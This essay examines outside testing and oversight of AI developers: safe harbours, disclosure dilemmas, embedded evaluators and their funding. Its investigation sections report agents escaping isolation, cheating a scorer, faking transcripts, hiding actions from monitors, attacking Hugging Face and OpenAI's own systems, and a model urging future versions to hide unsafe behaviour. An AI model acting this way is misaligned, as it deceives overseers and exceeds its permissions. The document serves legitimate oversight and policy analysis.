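Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tests its product in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Meta and Anthropic had already made narrower promises of this kind but reserved "sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith, and the proposal would remove that discretion. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise these testers' accounts, would let them appeal, and would restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

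Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the proposal makes protection depend on conduct, judged afterwards. Anyone who causes harm or breaks the reporting rules loses it. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account access, because a developer watching someone extract instructions for a weapon has to decide at once whether to cut them off. The paper therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan has handled access to Meta's social media data. The paper concedes that the developer might accept only friendly institutions as partners.

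Even a protected researcher needs somewhere to report a flaw. At the 2024 workshop covered by Stanford HAI, Carlini said that when he found a flaw, he wrote a paper and posted it online. He did not know whom to warn when a flaw in one AI model also affected every company that had built a product on it. At the same event, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for disclosing AI flaws that included a process for settling disputes. AI needs such a process more than ordinary software does, because a developer may agree that its chatbot gave a certain answer but deny that the answer is a flaw.

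*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting programs at every developer for more than just security flaws, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the companies it affects. The centre matters because a trick that works on one model often works on competing models.

Adoption has been partial. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" in 2024 after seeing a draft of the first proposal, although the scope remained unclear. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, the group's blog post, named Cohere as the other exception at the time. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a ready-made safe harbour for companies to adopt. HackerOne's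 *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* waives conflicting terms of service and rules out legal action, even over bypassed technical locks, but only for research reported to the company. It does not promise to restore suspended accounts or provide an appeal.

When HackerOne launched it, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over their own programs. Under its terms, Anthropic accepts that researchers may publish what they find but asks them to coordinate the timing. Some developers now pay outsiders to report a wider range of problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with rewards that cover catastrophic risks. As of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have fully adopted either of Longpre's proposals.

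### When companies hit back

The best-known disputes involve social media companies, which faced uninvited researchers earlier than AI developers did.

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, whose browser extension recorded the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook. The company said the project collected data without permission and endangered users' privacy, and it cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. Its concern had a precedent, since an academic's app had earlier harvested the data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used. A senior official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The extension could still run in volunteers' browsers, but the team lost access to Facebook's own research tools.

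AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, ran a similar project on Instagram with about 1,500 volunteers. In 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group that the project broke its terms of service and European privacy law. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, which Facebook denied making. AlgorithmWatch closed the project that July because it could not afford to settle the dispute in court.

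X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the center reported that hate speech was spreading on the platform. X claimed that the center had gathered data in breach of contract and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, which he regarded as an attempt to punish the center for its speech, and X appealed.

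OpenAI's case is the closest to AI oversight, although it concerned campaigning rather than testing. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits, several of which had criticised its plan to restructure. They included The Midas Project and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI said it wanted to know who funded these critics and whether they were working with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. The demands went beyond those questions. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about a California AI safety bill, and that Encode objected and did not hand them over. The head of The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston, denied receiving any funding from Musk and said the subpoena had made it hard for his group to buy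 insurance.

None of these companies had to win in court to impose a cost, so a small group should plan for the cost of a dispute as well as its likely outcome. It should find a lawyer before it publishes, keep personal data out of its files where possible, and check that its insurance covers legal claims over what it publishes. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a more ambitious remedy by Deborah Raji, who led the *Gender Shades* follow-up. A board would certify auditors and a regulator would obtain the data for them, so they would no longer depend on a company's tolerance. Certified auditors would have something close to a mandate, but groups that failed to qualify might be worse off than before.

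### Deciding alone to publish

A lawful test can still reveal something that others could misuse. Suppose a group finds wording that makes several chatbots give working instructions for a biological weapon. Publishing the wording would warn the public and press developers to act, but it would also give it to anyone who wanted to use it.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the danger of deciding such things alone in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to act, so the action happens more often than it should, even if everyone is careful.

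Say that 20 groups have made the same discovery and that publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If five groups each have a 5% chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 23%. Real groups read the same research and share some blind spots, so their errors overlap and the true figure would be lower, falling to 5% if they all reasoned identically. A group that knows of only one or two others may also be wrong about how many there are.

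The simplest remedy is for the groups to talk before any of them publishes, because one may know of a danger that another has overlooked. If a group can't talk to the others but has reason to think they have the same finding, their silence is some evidence against publishing. The groups could also agree to follow the majority. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 11 are wrong is less than one in a billion, though it would be much higher if the groups tended to make the same mistakes.

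Giving every group a veto would be a mistake. If publication would do good and each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. A developer with a veto would also have a commercial reason to use it.

Coordination has other drawbacks. Every additional group that hears the details might leak them, and users stay exposed while the groups confer. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who are unsure of the rules often share dangerous findings only with close contacts, so people outside those circles neither hear the warning nor get a say. A coordination centre like the one proposed in 2025 could help by noticing when several groups report the same flaw, without telling any of them who the others are.

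Groups also have options between silence and full publication. A group could, for example, announce the flaw and its severity, give the wording that triggers it only to the affected developers and a government institute, and set a date for saying more. The date protects the group from a developer that keeps asking for more time. But a deadline makes sense only if someone can fix the problem. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so waiting 90 days may bring no repair, and the method could still be just as dangerous when the deadline arrives.

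## Working inside a company by invitation

An invited evaluator can examine things customers never see, including models the developer never intends to sell. In return, the developer usually decides what she may examine, whom she may question and how much she may publish. These terms limit what even a skilled evaluator can find out and what the public learns.

### Testing before a model is finished

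Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late, and its list of work, *Scheming research*, includes a piece calling for outside assessments of training runs. The weeks before a release leave too little time to detect unintended behaviour or check on risky uses inside the company, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*, an article about Apollo's new pilot project at OpenAI.

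Both problems have already come up. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tests only the finished model may notice that it hides errors, but will struggle to find out what in its training encouraged this. Internal use is a separate danger. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and about 95% of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Tests run only before product launches would not have covered that model.

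Early access is risky for the developer because it can expose training data and methods, which are among the things rivals most want. A company can reasonably want stricter rules for an outsider who sees these than for one who tests a nearly finished chatbot.

### What the terms decide

The scope of an invitation is the set of models, dates and questions the evaluator may examine. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. Because the scope covered each company as a whole, METR could ask how agents behaved at work. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR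 urges independent root-cause investigations*. A narrower scope can still produce useful results if the evaluator publishes the limits with them.

Access to staff matters because documents contain only what somebody thought to write down. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received unredacted internal material and written answers, and it also interviewed key employees. An engineer can tell an evaluator that a log is incomplete, or that a safeguard was switched off during the week in question, but is less likely to do so with her manager in the room.

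The evaluator should also choose the method, because a developer could, even unintentionally, pick one that was bound to miss the problem. OpenAI has described its earlier outside tests as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. But choosing the method helps little if the developer allows too little time or computing power to carry it out.

A company may also demand a say over publication, either by approving the whole text or only by redacting particular passages. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Under this arrangement the evaluator controls the conclusions but the company controls much of the evidence, so readers sometimes have to take a judgement on trust.

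Outside evaluators can get good access without getting good publication rights. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept its devices in the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. The evaluators had no right to independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected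 its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The two sides also need to agree in advance what happens when they disagree. At a minimum, the evaluator needs the right to tell readers that something important is missing. It helps if the evaluator has published unwelcome findings before, as METR did in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. METR wrote that the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

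### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how these terms work under pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those took part in the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

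OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to its San Francisco offices. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually frank about how the investigation went.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed publicly a day earlier, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But this answer also gives the company a somewhat milder explanation for what happened.

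METR had wanted much more. The Decoder reported that it had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover a later break-in, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans for preventing another. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

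OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, records of what individual agents thought and did, and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full record of the message board. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the transcripts or what was missing. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the data the investigators already had, because reconstructing the rest would take much longer, but invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

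On that second visit they found a way to measure how much the transcripts left out. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of the 15 to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones, and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

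Citing a specific number seems to have persuaded OpenAI after a general request for more data had failed. Other invited evaluators could use the same method whenever a company holds two records of the same events, by asking for one in full and using it to check whether the other is complete.

The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, and they needed the fuller data to piece together the agents' large joint projects. A report based on the original two days would have missed both. But each extra visit depended on a new invitation, and a company with less interest in the answer could have stopped inviting them after the first visit.

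Even six days was a short time, and most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI. They ran most of this analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of the analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but wrote that they might not have noticed if it had.

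METR also set out the terms for redaction. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work from the start, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The statement is useful because the investigators could have changed it if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it.

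OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote they wrote that they knew a report like this might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive claims. Few evaluators admit to such pressure, and their candour makes the report more credible. But it also weakens the report's credibility, because readers now know that the investigators softened or rearranged some things with future access in mind and can't tell which. The investigators could have largely solved this by publishing a list of the changes they made at the company's suggestion, with factual corrections kept separate from changes of tone.

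Some critics thought the scope was the bigger problem. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, said that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, he thought the agents' break-in at OpenAI itself mattered more for judging the incident's severity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about secrecy. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

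The critics are right that nobody independent examined the later break-in, at least in this investigation. OpenAI's own published account covered the whole two months of the incident in less depth, but the investigators did not see it in advance or check it. Although the investigators' report was narrow, people learned far more from it about the agents' behaviour than they would have otherwise.

### The dispute over who controls the report

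On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, each pledged to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later they should have "editorial independence".

Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published the open letter on minimum conditions. It has five:

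- Evaluators keep full editorial control. They are not owned or governed by an AI company, have no other significant business with the company they examine, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
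- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees, except where this would expose the data of customers and other third parties.

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that allowed a developer to block publication of confidential information.

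Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not apply to all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

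The fear of leaks is reasonable, and evaluators can reduce the risk. For example, the confidentiality levels that METR (2026) uses limit the harm that one disloyal or careless person could do. A ban on working at two companies would be easier to accept if it covered only individuals. Banning whole organisations would do much more harm, because they could no longer compare companies side by side.

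Redaction is harder when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company rewards its model in training may be valuable to a rival and may also be why the model deceives people. No redaction rule can fully separate the two. An independent person who saw the full text could decide disputed cases, but neither company has announced such an arbiter.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted

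METR published its proposals on 14 October, including private staff interviews and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters, Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* give the details of OpenAI's program.

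| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | Broader questions than in the first tier | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge this publicly |
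| Anthropic, third tier: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may make narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; agreed models, periods and employees | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
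| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring, agreed in outline | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run | Reports planned |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Internal resources needed for that work | Reports planned |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

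(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the forum's conditions but fall short in at least one respect. The letter allows companies to withhold the data of customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its model architecture. This may matter little for most questions about risk but could matter for some.

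The first tier is more troubling because SecureBio has a reason to please Anthropic while Anthropic can block its report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. A company can sensibly try out an unfamiliar evaluator on a small job, and SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic could reduce SecureBio's incentive to please it by publishing the criteria for promotion and committing not to refuse promotion because of unfavourable findings.

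Goodfire's role at OpenAI also differs from the others. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, since the main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as a full outside check.

### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program doesn't deliver the access Altman promised. She says that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, though an actual employee could do both.

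Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

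Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list believes that a monitoring system failed for two weeks. If she contacts Apollo, OpenAI will learn that she did. If Apollo then finds the failure in the logs, it can report it. If the logs for those weeks are missing, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to report the failure, and without it readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Many engineers would probably not contact Apollo.

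There is a reasonable argument for formal confirmation, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and it is easier to hold a company to a signed statement than to an unnamed engineer's remark. This is a weaker argument for letting the company know who wants to talk, because an evaluator could speak to people in private and still ask for confirmation before publishing.

OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to more employees. Its announcement linked the program to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. Mowshowitz accepts that the program may satisfy that accord, but not that it satisfies Altman's pledge of 12 September. That seems right on the published terms, because access to selected people, models and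 periods is considerably less than employee-like access, even if it turns out to be a first step towards it.

The subject was especially sensitive because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers said they believed this was a pretext for firing them over their safety advocacy. In a letter to the board, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed auditors and not to use their dismissal as a reason to back away from it.

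OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited the handling of information as the reason. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell what information was involved, what the further misconduct was, or whether someone less outspoken would have been dismissed for comparable conduct. Mowshowitz, who is openly critical of OpenAI, reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, though this is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

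Whichever account is true, embedded evaluators have a problem, because an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs has good reason to be careful about what she tells an outsider. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The approved list in Apollo's agreement gives a clear rule for that project, but an anxious employee may read it mainly as a warning.

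### What six people can cover

METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo will have six inside OpenAI for four months. That is much more staff time than three people for six days, but still little compared with what they have to examine.

Six people working full time for four months have about 4,000 hours. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and one million tokens is about 750,000 words of ordinary English, which takes around 50 hours to read. If Apollo's team did nothing but read, it would finish about 80 transcripts of that length. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation often ran to many millions of tokens.

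If it chose those 80 at random from 20,000 agents and found no misbehaviour, up to almost 4% of the agents could still have misbehaved, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is more than 700 agents, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

Apollo will have access to behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have already flagged, and it can use AI to search the rest. But monitors can miss things, as METR and Redwood showed in their pilot, and the AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation were often easily misled. Somebody therefore has to check the monitors and the AI readers too.

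In the pilot, two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in just three weeks. Apollo has a harder task because one claim it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Six people could support that claim only for the models and periods they examined, and only for attempts their search methods would have caught.

It helps to use several organisations, as the forum's letter recommends. OpenAI's four evaluators look at different parts of the problem, so together they may cover more than four teams with the same brief. But OpenAI says that this first phase focuses on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, and the four agreements mostly leave out the danger of criminals misusing a released model.

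The public has little evidence so far by which to judge embedded evaluation. By the end of November 2026 it had the report on the Hugging Face attack and the short summary of the monitoring pilot, both from work that began before the September pledges. Apollo had not announced a start date for its project. If the project began on the day OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months would end in mid-March 2027.

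## Funding the work and staying independent

Testing advanced AI is expensive, and the people it protects rarely pay for it directly. The head of the model evaluation company EquiStamp said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that clients want a harder hacking test built on "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000. An evaluator therefore needs backers, who can influence what it tests, how thoroughly it tests, and how it words the results.

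### Who can pay

| Source of money | Example | Pressure on the evaluator | What would reduce the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluators | To please the client so that it hires the evaluator again | A fixed fee paid in advance, and a cap on income from any one client |
| Philanthropy | Grants to METR | To study what donors already worry about | Donors who disagree with each other, and long grants |
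| Investors | Vals AI's $40 million round | To grow quickly, perhaps by selling to the companies it tests | A published list of investors' stakes in developers |
| A shared pool | The proposed AI Assessment Fund | To keep tests cheap and narrow enough for the companies that fill the pool | Compulsory contributions, and a board without company members |
| The state | The UK AI Security Institute funds METR | To fit ministers' priorities | Budgets fixed for several years, from more than one government |

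The fee for an evaluation is the most obvious problem, but the evaluator's other business with the developer may be a bigger one. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic is paying for this work directly because it considers it urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a much broader commercial alliance with Anthropic, which eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) dates to December 2025. Anthropic described a dedicated Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Accenture's head spoke of embedding AI across its clients' organisations.

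A harsh report by Faculty could therefore damage a product that another part of Accenture promotes. The two companies' press releases did not address this conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The arrangement also appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they examine. Faculty's staff may still do careful work, but changing how Anthropic pays for the evaluation would not remove the conflict.

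Philanthropy avoids that problem, and there is now much more of it. In October 2024 METR announced about $17 million from a group of donors (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months (METR's *Updates*). CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR's tax filing reports for all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a commitment can cover several years. The 2024 grant alone was larger than that year's reported contributions, so at least some of it must have counted towards other years. METR has clearly grown, but the $71 million can't be taken as its annual budget.

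Many donors who fund AI evaluators fear that humanity could lose control of AI, so an evaluator might find it easier to raise money for a test of scheming than for a study of errors in welfare decisions. Donors can therefore influence what evaluators study without giving them instructions.

For-profit evaluators have grown too. Vals AI, which measures how well models do professional work, raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million (Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*). The company reported eight times as much revenue as in all of 2025, and its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Its partners Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Investing in Vals* that public tests leak into training data and that models can top a leaderboard yet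 struggle with real work. These are good reasons to buy Vals AI's services. However, Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in Mistral and xAI, so it has a financial interest in both Vals AI and some of the developers whose models Vals AI tests.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an association the developers set up. Pooling the money would stop any one company from punishing an evaluator by withholding a fee. It would do less to counter interests the companies share, such as keeping tests short, especially if they could leave the fund at any time.

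Government backing has not always kept evaluators independent of AI developers. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* noted that Scale's main business was supplying training data for AI. Four months later Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive.

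### Ties that remain when no money changes hands

An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on them. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But in a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

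Free use is easier to give up than access to unreleased models. The Hugging Face investigation consumed about $400,000 worth, which is less than 1% of METR's new commitments. METR's total use is presumably far higher, but a well-funded evaluator could pay for much of its use of released products. It can't buy access to an unreleased model, because only the developer can grant that.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He traced short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, although 20 or more are often needed according to the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then received only four days, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. It could have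 refused to test, but then the public would have had neither its results nor its account of how little time it was given.

Equity is simpler to deal with. A researcher who leaves a developer may still own shares that would lose value after a damaging report. She can sell them or recuse herself from work on that company. She can also disclose them, but readers then have to guess how much the shares affected her judgement.

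Careers and friendships are harder to manage. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Developers also hire from evaluators, so a young tester may be evaluating a future employer. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. A friend inside a company can explain how its systems really work, but it is unpleasant to publish that the friend's team was careless.

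### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

Gujarat already required yearly environmental audits from factories with a high potential to pollute. The state's pollution regulator approved the auditors, but each factory picked one and negotiated the fee. An auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

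The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
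- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the readings soon afterwards, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

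Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, which is good evidence that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings are normally spread, so this was a modest average improvement. Most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

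The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how well any one would work alone. This matters for AI because some of the changes would carry over much more easily than others.

Central payment is the easiest part to apply to AI, because a fund could pay evaluators much as it paid the auditors who inspected chimneys. Random assignment is harder when perhaps two or three teams in the world can do a particular test. A fund could still choose at random among the teams qualified for each type of work, or at least stop the developer from choosing.

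Back-checks would suit tests that end in a number. Suppose a second team repeats a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. If the evaluator has falsified 10 results, the chance that the second team repeats at least one of them is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

The developer would have to preserve the version and give the second team the same access. Honest teams would also get somewhat different results, because a model's score depends on the tools and instructions a tester gives it. A mismatch would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than it was in Gujarat. Back-checks would work less well for a judgement, such as METR's view that a staff survey was poor evidence, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

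In Gujarat, the law required factories to admit an auditor, and the regulator could punish a factory that broke a numerical limit. Both conditions are mostly missing in AI, where a developer can turn an evaluator away no matter who pays. More truthful reports about AI might change developers' behaviour much less if nobody can act on them.

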